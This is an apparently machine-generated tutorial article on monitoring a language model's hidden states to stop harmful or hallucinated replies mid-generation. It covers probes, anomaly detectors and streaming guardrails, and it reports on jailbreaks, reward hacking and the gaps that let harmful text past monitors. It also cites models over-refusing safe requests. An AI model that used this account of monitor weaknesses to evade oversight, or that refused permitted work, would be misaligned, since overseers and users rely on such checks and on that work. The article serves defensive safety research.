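# Monitoring a Language Model's Internal States to Stop Its Output Mid-Generation

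## How a language model writes, and what a monitor inside it can read

Internal monitoring means supervising a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) by reading the numbers it computes while it writes. A small extra program, the monitor, takes some of those numbers at each step, turns them into a score and halts the response when the score meets a rule the operator has set. The aim is to cut off a dangerous or false answer before the user has seen all of it. In one version, engineers first record the numbers that accompany acceptable answers, and the monitor stops a response if its numbers fall outside the region expected from those recordings.

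*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind detectors that Google DeepMind now runs in public versions of Gemini, though the study covers users' requests and not the model's replies. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) covers replies and came with ready-made monitors for 29 open models.

### One answer, token by token

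A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the textbook's example, the probabilities after "so long and thanks for" include 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the" and 0.15 for "your". In a loop called decoding, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77.

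Suppose a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the operator's software silently puts a system prompt before the question. This is a standing instruction, such as to answer concisely and correctly. The model processes both, and the most probable next token is "Charles". The software selects it, sends it to the user's screen and appends it to the input. "Darwin" is now the most probable next token, so the software selects it next. The user can see "Charles" before the model has computed the probabilities used to select "Darwin".

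The software often draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one. The same question can therefore produce different answers, and an unlucky draw becomes part of the text that every later token depends on.

### Layers and hidden states

Between the tokens that go in and the probabilities that come out stands a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more in the transformer, the standard design that Jurafsky and Martin describe. Each token enters the stack as a vector, which is just a list of numbers: 512 of them in the original transformer, several thousand in many recent models. Each layer then adds two things to the vector. An attention step mixes in information from the vectors at earlier positions, and a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position by itself. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large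 Language Models* (2026) gives the sum as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. That vector is a hidden state. There is one for each layer at each position, so a model with 40 layers leaves 8,000 of them behind in a reply of 200 tokens. After the last layer, L, the model rescales the vector (LN, for layer normalisation), multiplies it by a matrix W_U with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and passes the resulting scores through the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

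p(next token) = softmax(W_U · LN(h_L))

In the Darwin example, the model produces "Charles" from the hidden states at the last position of the prompt. After adding "Charles" to the text, it computes a new column of hidden states at that word's position, one per layer, and produces "Darwin" from the top one.

These vectors are worth reading because each holds far more information than the single token that comes out of it. *AERIC* (2026), which presents a monitor for subtly harmful dialogue, starts from the observation that hidden states can contain information about where a reply is heading that a reader could not fully recover from the visible text. But a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a sentence begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it" and may go on "was too tired" or "was too wide". At "it", nothing has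 settled whether the pronoun means the chicken or the road. The vector there may carry traces of both meanings, and a monitor reading it at that point cannot use the later words that would settle which one is right.

### Probes

The usual instrument for reading a hidden state is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the vector. In its simplest form, the one Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, start from in their work at Anthropic, it is a single weighted sum:

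p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

A two-dimensional example shows how the probe works. Let w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1, and suppose three successive tokens of a reply have the hidden states (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The weighted sums are −2, −0.5 and 1, so the probe's outputs p are 0.12, 0.38 and 0.73. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.7, the third token triggers the alarm. The points where p is exactly 0.5 form a straight line, which the reply crosses between the second and third tokens. In a real model, these points form a flat surface in a space of thousands of dimensions.

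To find w and b, researchers run labeled text (harmful or harmless, say) through the model, save the hidden states, and adjust w and b until the resulting scores match the labels as closely as possible. Kramár and colleagues use the states from a single layer near the middle of the model. *SingProbe Technical Report* combines states from several layers and produces separate scores at every token for unsafe content, hallucination, and the user's intent. The labels often apply to a whole exchange, as they do for Cunningham and colleagues, so training also has to determine which tokens make a bad reply bad.

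A probe needs very little extra computation because the model already computes the hidden states as it writes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models on the same monitoring task, while using roughly a millionth of the computation.

Researchers have built probes and similar monitors to detect harmful content, hallucinations and cheating. Hallucination is fluent output that the facts or the given source do not support. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors about the world from inconsistency with the prompt, the supplied material or the reply's own logic. Cheating, or "reward hacking", means passing the test that grades a task without doing the task, for instance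 by copying a solution from memory after being told to work it out. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, September 2026) reports on probes for detecting it.

### Three kinds of check

Many safety checks run only after the response is finished. Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, which are separate models that classify text, work this way by default. Checking the whole reply is best for accuracy. But if the text has been streaming to the user, they have already seen any harmful content by the time the check finishes, and if the operator holds the text back until then, the user has to wait.

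A separate model can instead read the partial text as it grows. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines this check formally. At each step, the guard takes the user's request, the tokens so far and the newest token, and returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). Anthropic's earlier classifier, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), scored text this way. Once it stopped a response, the user did not see the rest, and the system could not reverse the decision.

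A partial reply is harder to judge than a complete one because it can still continue in different ways. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. In the first training set for the paper's guard, about 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by judging the request and ignoring the reply. When tested on pairs of replies to the same request, one safe and one unsafe, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. The researchers had to train it further on 106,043 replies written to correct this, including many that turn harmful only midway. Their guard reads text, but a probe could learn the same shortcut, because it too is trained to use whatever separates the safe examples from the unsafe ones.

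An internal monitor reads the writing model's own hidden states. *AERIC* requires that the monitor use only what the model computes during ordinary decoding, without running the model a second time. In its tests, the monitor increased average response time by 2.34%, compared with 79.40% for a separate streaming guard. However, only someone who runs the model can read its hidden states, whereas Wang and colleagues could test their text-reading guard on GPT-4o from outside. A probe fitted to one model also does not carry over to another, because different models arrange their internal vectors differently. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by reading attention maps, the tables of how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Their monitor worked on models that were not used in its training, added less than 8% to computing time, and can also halt a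 reply partway. Because it does not read hidden states, it is closely related to an internal monitor but is not one in the strict sense.

"Streaming guardrail" is the common name for any check that can stop a reply before it is finished, whether the check uses the text or the model's hidden states.

### How to score a detector

Most published results use one of two measures, which can give very different impressions of the same detector. Suppose a monitor scores four bad replies and ten acceptable ones. The bad replies score 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. Three of the acceptable replies score 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45, and the other seven score 0.35 or less.

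AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen bad reply scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Four bad replies and ten acceptable ones make 40 pairs. The bad reply at 0.90 scores higher than all ten acceptable ones, the one at 0.70 higher than nine, the one at 0.50 higher than eight, and the one at 0.40 higher than seven. That makes 34 of the 40 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

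But an operator has to pick a threshold. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of bad cases the detector catches when it wrongly flags a stated share of good ones. If the operator accepts a false positive rate of 10%, or one acceptable reply in ten, they can set the threshold at 0.65. The detector then wrongly flags the acceptable reply that scored 0.80 and catches the bad ones that scored 0.90 and 0.70, for a recall of 50%. If the operator accepts no false alarms, the threshold has to be above 0.80 and recall falls to 25%, although the AUROC is still 0.85.

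In *AERIC*, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.71 on DiaSafety, a set of dialogues with subtle harms, against 0.68 for the separate guard, but their margins of error overlap. On a set of harmful advice, it reached 0.86 against 0.82. These results use the score at the end of each reply, so they measure how well the monitor sorts replies and give little indication of how early it could have stopped one. To decide when to stop a reply, the researchers chose a threshold that caused false alarms on at most 10% of safe cases in a separate calibration set. At that threshold, the monitor raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64% of the requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, when it read Qwen3-8B, and on 47% when it read a Gemma model. HarmBench contains no harmless requests, so this test cannot show whether false alarms stayed within 10% on new material.

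### The proposal as an argument

The case for halting a reply when its hidden states leave the expected region rests on five premises:

1. Hidden states carry a sign of the defect.
2. Engineers can fit a boundary around the states of acceptable output.
3. A state that crosses the boundary means that the output is bad.
4. The alarm comes in time.
5. Stopping is better than going on.

All five have to hold for the same defect in the same system, and each can fail for a different reason. An AUROC well above 0.5 is decent evidence that hidden states carry some sign, but it doesn't show what that sign represents. Goodfire looked for the web passages that most strongly activated its signal for cheating, and one was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during the speed test. This is better evidence that the signal represents cheating than a score alone, because the passages are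 unrelated to the simple coding examples from which the researchers derived the signal.

Whether an alarm can come in time depends largely on the defect. A dangerous procedure may take several paragraphs, so stopping at an alarm in the first one still withholds most of it. A wrong surname in the answer about Darwin would be complete as soon as it appeared. Whether to stop then depends on the consequences, and Lenin and colleagues leave that decision to the application, which may instead replace the rest of the reply or let it finish and send it for review.

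This proposal differs from most of the probes above in its premises about the boundary. A probe learns from examples of both good and bad output, so it may miss bad output that doesn't resemble those examples. A boundary around acceptable states needs only acceptable examples, so in principle it could catch a defect that nobody has thought to label. It would also react to a rare dialect or an odd but harmless request if the acceptable examples contained nothing similar. How often that happens depends on how engineers define the expected region and draw its edge.

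## What counts as an expected region of hidden states

Engineers separate acceptable hidden states from unacceptable ones in three main ways. They can collect hidden states from acceptable output alone and measure how far a new state lies from them. They can also collect states from bad output and check which group a new state is closer to. Or they can train a classifier on labelled examples of both, without defining regions. Only a monitor built from acceptable states alone is strictly an anomaly detector, although researchers often use the word "anomaly" more loosely. The choice matters because the same hidden state can trigger one of these monitors and not another.

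### Distance from acceptable states alone

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) model only safe data and flag whatever lies far from it, because new attacks and new kinds of harm keep appearing.

Ordinary straight-line distance is a poor measure of "far", because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. The standard remedy is the Mahalanobis distance. Engineers compute the mean μ of the acceptable states and their covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The distance of a new state h is then

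MD(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The term h − μ is the offset from the centre. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, gives less weight to offsets in directions where acceptable states vary a lot and more weight to offsets in directions where they hardly vary. Some papers take the square root of the whole expression, which changes the values but not the ranking of states.

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates, x and y. Acceptable states have a mean of (0, 0), a variance of 4 in x and 0.25 in y, and no correlation between the two. The formula becomes x²/4 + y²/0.25. The state (3, 0) scores 9/4 = 2.25. The state (0, 1.5) scores 2.25/0.25 = 9, even though it is half as far from the centre in a straight line. If acceptable states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve, here in two dimensions), 95% of them score below 5.99, so a threshold set there raises a false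 alarm on one acceptable state in twenty. The boundary is an ellipse four times as wide as it is high. The state (3, 0) falls inside it and passes, while (0, 1.5) falls outside and raises an alarm.

With thousands of coordinates, the expected region looks more like a shell than a filled ellipse. The average Mahalanobis score of the acceptable states equals the number of dimensions, so it is 1,000 in 1,000 dimensions. For Gaussian data, the standard deviation of those scores is only about 45, so almost no acceptable state lies near the centre. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, found such a shell in 10,000 safe texts, each represented by 1,024 numbers. They separated these texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUROC of 0.733 using straight-line distance and 0.944 using Mahalanobis distance.

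The finished guardrail uses a more elaborate measure, based on which safe texts are nearest to a new text. It needs no harmful examples for training and can check a growing reply every 20 tokens. But its vectors come from three separate models that turn text into numbers, so it is a streaming guardrail, not an internal monitor. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, it caught 95% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones, while the best competing system wrongly flagged 75.2%. But the safe texts were mostly instructions to a chatbot, so some of the distance between safe and harmful texts may reflect the difference between instructions and tweets.

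Chen and colleagues tested the idea on the hidden states of six language models. Mahalanobis distance from safe data gave AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.91, while an ordinary probe trained on safe and unsafe examples reached 0.97 to 0.99. Using only safe examples was therefore considerably less accurate on this test, though an operator might accept that for a chance to detect harms that no training set contains.

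### Which acceptable states, and how many regions

The formula does not specify which hidden states to fit. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) used Mahalanobis distance to rank answers by quality. When they averaged the hidden states over a whole answer and measured the distance of that average, the ranking was mostly no better than chance. Measuring the distance at each token and then averaging the distances improved the ranking on nearly every dataset.

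Averaging a reply's hidden states before scoring them can discard the information that distinguishes abnormal replies from normal ones. *AP-OOD* (2026) illustrates this with normal and abnormal sequences that have the same mean. In one dimension, for example, a reply with states at −5 and 5 has the same average as one with both states at 0. Scoring each token separately avoids this problem, and a monitor has to do that anyway to stop a reply partway.

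A boundary that needs no bad examples can still depend on someone's judgement of which examples are good. Vazhentsev and colleagues used only tokens from answers that had passed a correctness check, either an exact match with the known answer or a high enough score from an automatic grader. Compared with using all answers, this improved the ranking by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the datasets, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On one of those, a medical question set, the cut-off also mattered, because a lax one let in wrong answers and a strict one threw out right ones.

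Acceptable hidden states may also form more than one region. Imagine two equal clusters of acceptable states on a line, one around −3 and the other around 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to both has its mean at 0, so it gives the smallest distance to a state at 0, where there are almost no acceptable states. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that the hidden states of translation models do form several clusters, and identifies the assumption of a single cluster as the main weakness of Mahalanobis distance for generated text.

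Chen and colleagues deal with this by grouping safe inputs into clusters, each with its own centre. They first pass the hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites it as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. In some of their models, 4,096 numbers become 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active for a given input. Similar safe inputs tend to share active features. One version of the method keeps only the features that are most often active and uses them to measure a new input's distance from the nearest cluster centre. The improvement in AUROC over plain Mahalanobis distance depends heavily on the model. On Llama 3 8B, this version raised it from 0.913 to 0.937. On GPT-oss-20B, a second version, which adjusts the autoencoder to each cluster, raised it from 0.843 to 0.919. On Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 26B, the best version was only 0.003 ahead.

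### Subtracting the distance from general text

Mahalanobis distance adds up offsets in every direction, including directions that have nothing to do with whether the output is acceptable. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined this in an image classifier. Only the 120 directions with the largest variance separated familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones. The remaining directions contributed about the same amount to both, and there were enough of them to swamp the difference. The researchers' fix was the relative Mahalanobis distance:

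RMD(h) = MD(h) − MD₀(h)

Here MD₀ is the distance from a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad background set. In directions where the two Gaussians are alike, the two distances cancel. AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81 on the image test, and from 0.75 to 0.92 on virtual assistant requests processed by the language model BERT. The advantage disappeared after the researchers trained BERT further on the task itself, when both distances gave an AUROC of about 0.98.

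For models that generate text, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, took the background from C4, a large collection of web pages. Their model was trained to summarise BBC articles, and the detector had to distinguish these from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Using the hidden states of the input, they obtained an AUROC of 0.651 with plain distance and 0.828 with relative distance. A negative relative score means that the text is closer to the BBC articles than to C4, and a positive score means the opposite.

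In the two-coordinate example, suppose the general corpus also has its mean at (0, 0), with a variance of 16 in x and 0.25 in y. The states (0, 1.5) and (6, 0) both have a plain distance of 9 from acceptable output. Their distances from the general corpus are 9 and 2.25, and subtracting these leaves relative scores of 0 and 6.75. The first state scores 0 because it is just as unusual for general text as for acceptable replies. The second keeps most of its score because it is unusual for acceptable replies but fairly ordinary for general text.

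However, a state unlike any text in either collection can also have a relative score near zero. The original reason for modelling acceptable output was to catch such unforeseen states.

### Comparing two regions, or learning a dividing line

If engineers have examples of bad output, they can replace the general corpus with those. The score then becomes a contrast:

contrast(h) = MD_acceptable(h) − MD_bad(h)

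The contrast is positive when the state lies closer to the bad region, after allowing for the shape of each region. Suppose the bad states in the example have their mean at (8, 0) and the same variances as the acceptable ones, 4 and 0.25. Alarms go off above 5.99 for the plain distance, above 0 for the contrast, and above p = 0.5 for a probe trained on equal numbers of good and bad examples.

| Hidden state | Distance from acceptable | Distance from bad | Contrast | Probe's output p |
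|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 6.25 | −4 | 0.12 |
| (0, 1.5) | **9** | 25 | −16 | 0.0003 |
| (4.5, 0) | 5.06 | 3.06 | **2** | **0.73** |
| (6, 0) | **9** | 1 | **8** | **0.98** |

(Bold marks a score that raises an alarm.)

The anomaly detector flags the state (0, 1.5) because it is unlike the acceptable states, but the contrast and the probe both place it firmly on the acceptable side because it is even less like the bad ones. The contrast and the probe flag (4.5, 0), which is closer to the bad region, but the anomaly detector misses it because it is within the normal spread of acceptable output.

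The probe agrees with the contrast here because both compute a weighted sum. The two regions have the same variances, so the squared terms cancel and the contrast simplifies to 4x − 16. Because y has dropped out, a state could move a thousand units up or down without changing the score. Ren and colleagues made the general point in their 2022 paper that, under certain conditions, relative distance reduces to logistic regression, the usual method of fitting a linear probe. When the two regions have different shapes, the contrast's boundary is curved. A classifier trained directly on labels needs only weights that separate its training examples, not means or covariances.

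The coordinates (0, 1.5) don't show whether the alarm has caught a new kind of harm or interrupted a good reply. Inside the region, distance-based methods also cannot pick out ambiguous cases that look familiar, as *LM-Polygraph* (2023) warns.

Some designs combine these approaches. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that measures an input's distance from a safe centre and from an unsafe one, and flags the input if even the smaller distance is large. In the example, the smaller distance for (0, 1.5) is 9, so such a guard would flag it as unfamiliar instead of passing it as safe. The detector in *AP-OOD* can begin with no abnormal examples and use them as they become available. Vazhentsev and colleagues train a regression on Mahalanobis distances from every layer to predict answer quality. This often works as well as or better than using the best single layer. There is therefore no sharp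 line between an anomaly detector and a classifier, and it is useful to ask how much a particular monitor has learned from bad examples.

### TrajGuard: two regions and a judge

TrajGuard uses the contrast between two regions to stop replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted one region to the hidden states of 8,000 benign requests and the other to those of 10,000 malicious requests. They left out harmful replies because models refuse many malicious requests and the replies are often missing or cut short. TrajGuard therefore judges a reply by comparing its hidden states with those of requests.

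This choice is based on how hidden states changed during jailbreaks. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, they often overlapped with those of benign instructions, but they drifted towards the malicious region as the model wrote its harmful reply and the reply became more specific. This is evidence for the first premise of the argument for halting, that hidden states carry a sign of the defect, and a reason to keep monitoring them after the prompt ends.

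At each token, TrajGuard does the following:

1. In each of eight layers, it averages the hidden states of the last three tokens and compresses the result to 64 numbers. The researchers chose the layers using a separate set of jailbreaks.
2. It computes the distance from the benign region minus the distance from the malicious one, separately for each layer.
3. It averages each layer's result over a window of eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then averages across the layers to get r_t.
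4. It updates a moving average, p_t = 0.2 r_t + 0.8 p_(t−1), which starts at zero.
5. It raises an alarm if p_t has been at or above the threshold for three tokens in a row.

Suppose the threshold is 2, and r_t jumps from 0 to 5 and stays there. The moving average is then 1.00, 1.80, 2.44, 2.95, and 3.36 over the first five tokens. It passes the threshold at the third token, and the alarm goes off at the fifth. If r_t had fallen back to 0 after one token, the moving average would have peaked at 1 and the alarm would not have gone off. The real threshold is the 99.5th percentile of scores on benign validation data, which is meant to keep false positives to 0.5% or less.

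An alarm pauses the reply while a language model acting as judge reads the request and the partial reply and returns one word, safe or unsafe. In the main experiments, the judge was the same model that was writing the reply, with a different prompt. If the verdict is unsafe, generation stops. Otherwise, TrajGuard resets the moving average to zero and the model continues. Without the reset, the high scores already in the average could set off another alarm almost immediately.

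Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 52% to 75% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2% to 10% succeeded with TrajGuard, for an average defence rate of 95%.

The paper's abstract reports a false positive rate below 1.5%. On 200 ordinary instructions, TrajGuard produced no false positives with Vicuna-7B. On 250 safe requests that merely sound sensitive, it added only 1.5 percentage points, but the rate was already 37% with no defence running, presumably because the model itself refused so many of them. Users with such requests would therefore have been turned away more than a third of the time, with or without TrajGuard.

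The judge is the main reason the increase in false positives is small. When the researchers removed it and let the distance score alone stop replies, false positives on safe requests rose by 18.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the full system in the same test. The threshold was supposed to allow only 0.5%. The researchers explain that "geometric proximity does not strictly equate to semantic maliciousness". They also expect that specialised fields such as medicine and law may need new reference regions.

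These results are evidence against the third premise, that a state across the boundary means bad output, at least for TrajGuard's boundary. The system works well because it responds to a crossing by checking the text instead of relying on that premise.

### PCNET: a density model trained on hallucinations

PCNET targets hallucination, and it corrects replies instead of stopping them. In *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) describe factual states as filling a dense region and hallucinated states as straying from it. They measure this with a density model, which assigns higher values where training states are more common.

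A small neural network first compresses the hidden state from the model's last layer into 128 numbers, z. A probabilistic circuit, a network built from sums and products, then computes the density of z. Its lowest nodes give a density for each number separately. Product nodes multiply the densities of different groups of numbers, and sum nodes take weighted averages of alternative patterns. The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood:

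NLL(z) = −log p(z)

The sum nodes let the model represent several clusters at once. For the two clusters around −3 and 3, a sum node that averages two bell curves, one for each cluster, gives a score of about 1.6 at the centre of either cluster and 5.4 in the gap between them. The gap now counts as unusual, whereas a single Gaussian treated it as the most typical place.

So far this is an anomaly detector, but the training makes it something else. Nielsen and colleagues train PCNET on 250 factual and 250 hallucinated states, and minimise

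loss = 0.8 · NLL(z⁺) + 0.2 · max(0, 5 + log p(z⁻) − log p(z⁺))

averaged over the training examples, where z⁺ is a factual state and z⁻ a hallucinated one. The first term raises the density of factual states. The second penalises any pair in which the hallucinated state's log density is less than 5 below the factual one's. If the log densities are −2 for the factual state and −4 for the hallucinated one, the gap is 2 and the penalty inside the brackets is 3. Training then pushes the two apart until the gap reaches 5, at which point the factual state is about 148 times as dense.

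Training also adjusts the network that compresses the hidden state, so it can reshape the space until the known hallucinations fall outside the dense region. The researchers use labels again to set the threshold, choosing the value that best balances precision and recall on labelled validation data. The "anomaly" score is therefore partly the output of a trained classifier. A low density may mean that a state is unlike factual ones, or that it resembles the hallucinations used in training. The paper's ablations vary the number of training examples and the size of z, but none removes the hallucinated examples, so they don't show how well the density model would do by itself. One would need to know this to rely on the model for an unfamiliar kind of error.

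As a detector, PCNET reached AUROCs of up to 0.99. Across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, its average scores were between 0.91 and 0.98 on three question-answering datasets, and between 0.66 and 0.81 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Some of the wrong answers in the easier datasets are obviously wrong, such as "Paris" for Henry VIII's second wife, so the highest scores may be weak evidence of how well PCNET detects plausible mistakes.

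The correction method uses the same score as a gate. At each token it computes β = sigmoid(NLL − τ), where τ is the threshold. If β is below 0.05, the model picks its next token as usual. Otherwise, the method takes the eight most probable next tokens, works out the hidden state that each would lead to, and chooses the token c with the highest value of

log P(c) − β · NLL(z_c)

where P(c) is the model's probability for the token and z_c is the compressed hidden state that would follow it. Suppose β is 0.5. One candidate has a probability of 0.6 and leads to a state with an NLL of 4, and another has a probability of 0.3 and leads to an NLL of 1. Their values are −2.51 and −1.70, so the method picks the less probable token.

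The gate is needed because correction can damage outputs that were already right. When Nielsen and colleagues applied corrections at every token, they corrupted between 26% and 90% of factual outputs, depending on the model. For their own correction method, they report a corruption rate of 53.7% and a preservation rate of 79.3%. The caption of the results table defines corruption as the share of correct answers damaged without the gate and preservation as the share the gate protects, although the abstract presents both figures as achievements of the gated system. By the caption's definition, the gate leaves about a fifth of correct answers unprotected. Both figures vary by about 25 percentage points across models and runs.

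The gate's value is clearer on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Half of the test answers were correct before any intervention. Correcting every token left the share at 49%, so the method broke about as many answers as it repaired. With the gate, the share rose to 72%. The corruption count may also be somewhat too high. Of three answers that the paper prints as corrupted, one wrongly changes the county with a white horse on its flag from Kent to Hampshire, but the other two only replace a short correct answer with a longer correct one.

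## Turning a score at every token into a decision to stop

A monitor that can stop a reply partway has to judge unfinished replies, but the labels in its training data usually describe whole ones. Suppose a training set contains two replies to a user who asks how phishing emails work. Both open with "Phishing emails usually pretend to come from a company you trust." The first then explains how to recognise them, while the second provides an email designed to steal bank passwords. An annotator labels the first harmless (0) and the second harmful (1). The simplest way to train a probe is to copy each reply's label to all of its tokens.

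The opening now has both labels. Later text cannot affect the opening's hidden states, so they are identical in the two replies and the probe has to give them the same score, p. The usual training penalty, binary cross-entropy, is −log(p) for a token labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) for a token labelled 0. For each token of the opening, the two replies together add

−log(p) − log(1 − p)

The combined loss for a harmful and a harmless response with the same opening, −ln p − ln(1 − p), is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 1.39. A score of 0.1 would describe the harmless opening better, but it raises the loss to 2.41. Cunningham and colleagues explain that ordinary training therefore pushes the score on a shared opening towards 0.5, even though the opening is harmless.

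If nine in ten replies with this opening were harmless, the best score would be 0.1. But the probe learns how often such openings led to harmful replies in the training set, and that rate may be very different in ordinary use.

Engineers can avoid the contradiction by training a detector only on complete replies, but the detector then does badly on incomplete ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues tested this in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) with a 7-billion-parameter model that reads text. It wrongly flagged 7% of harmless replies when it read them to the end, and 37% when it scored the text as it grew and could stop midway.

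In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in a monitor that reads hidden states. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall into one number, where 1 is perfect. One version was trained with the reply's label on the last token alone, so nothing in the training kept its earlier scores low. Its F1 was 0.84 when only the final score counted, but fell to 0.51 when a high score at any token could raise the alarm.

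### Averaging the scores and weighting the loss

Anthropic's first streaming classifier, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, learned to predict the label of the whole reply at every token. Its developers got better results by replacing each score with the highest score so far. This suits streaming, where one high score is enough to end the reply. But only the highest-scoring token then influences training, which can make it hard to find good weights.

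In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues keep the whole-reply labels and make two other changes. They first average the probe's weighted sums over the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (1/M) · Σ (w·h_(t−k) + b), summed over k = 0 to M − 1

with M = 16. They then give each position its own weight in the loss:

loss = Σ_t a_t · BCE(y, sigmoid(z̄_t))

a_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

Here y is the label of the whole exchange, BCE is the binary cross-entropy, and the weights a_t add up to 1. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

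If the harmful phishing reply had only two positions, with z̄ = −4 in the opening and z̄ = 3 in the harmful part, their weights would be 0.001 and 0.999. The opening's low score has a cross-entropy of 4.02, because the reply's label is 1, but after weighting it would add only 0.004 to the loss. With equal weights it would add 2.01, and training would push the opening's score up. If a harmless reply had the same two scores, the mistaken 3 would get nearly all the weight and add 3.05 to the loss. Low scores in a harmful reply therefore add very little to the loss as long as some part of the reply scores high, while any high score in a harmless reply adds a lot.

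The labels still don't show which part of a reply is harmful. If the harmful replies in the training set share an innocent word that the harmless ones lack, a high score on that word would lower the loss just as well. Averaging reduces this risk, because the word would have to raise the mean of 16 tokens by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues tested both changes on stored attempts to get past the safeguards. Each change alone reduced the number of misses, and using both reduced it most. The combination also did better than training on the highest score so far. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer windows led to more misses.

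### From ten scores to an alarm

During use, Anthropic's system replaces the 16-token average with a moving average like TrajGuard's, which requires storing only one number. Suppose the average starts at zero, and each new average is 0.3 times the latest score plus 0.7 times the previous average. A reply turns harmful at token 6, and the operator sets the threshold at 0.6. The scores below are made up and already lie between 0 and 1, whereas Anthropic's system averages the weighted sums before converting them to that range. Bold marks the first alarm under each rule.

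| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.90** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Moving average | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | **0.61** | 0.69 | 0.76 |

A rule that acts on any single token stops the reply at token 3, when it is still harmless. If the reply had stayed harmless, stopping it would have been a false interruption. The moving average reaches only 0.31 at token 3 and triggers the alarm at token 8, so the user may see two or three harmful tokens first.

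Li, Sheng and colleagues instead count high-scoring tokens and stop the output at the k-th. With k = 3 and the same threshold, the alarm comes at token 7, because tokens 3, 6 and 7 are the first three to qualify. In their tests, raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. The count never goes down, so scattered errors in a long reply can add up to an alarm.

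Smoothing can miss short harmful replies. Even if every score were 1, the moving average in the example would be 0.3 after one token, 0.51 after two and 0.66 after three, so it could never stop a harmful answer of one or two tokens. Lenin and colleagues point out that this problem tends not to show up in benchmarks because most of their harmful replies are long. Their rule for HaloGuard 2.0 stops a reply if one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. On the sequence above, it would ignore the spike at token 3 and stop at token 8, but it could also stop a one-word answer. TrajGuard instead adds a delay by requiring three crossings in a row on top of a moving average.

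Choosing thresholds on the test data can also inflate a result. Lenin and colleagues picked theirs by trying many combinations on the test benchmarks. When they chose the rule on half of each benchmark and tested it on the other half, F1 was 83.3 on a scale of 100, compared with 83.6 originally, so the effect was small in this case.

### Labelling the point where harm begins

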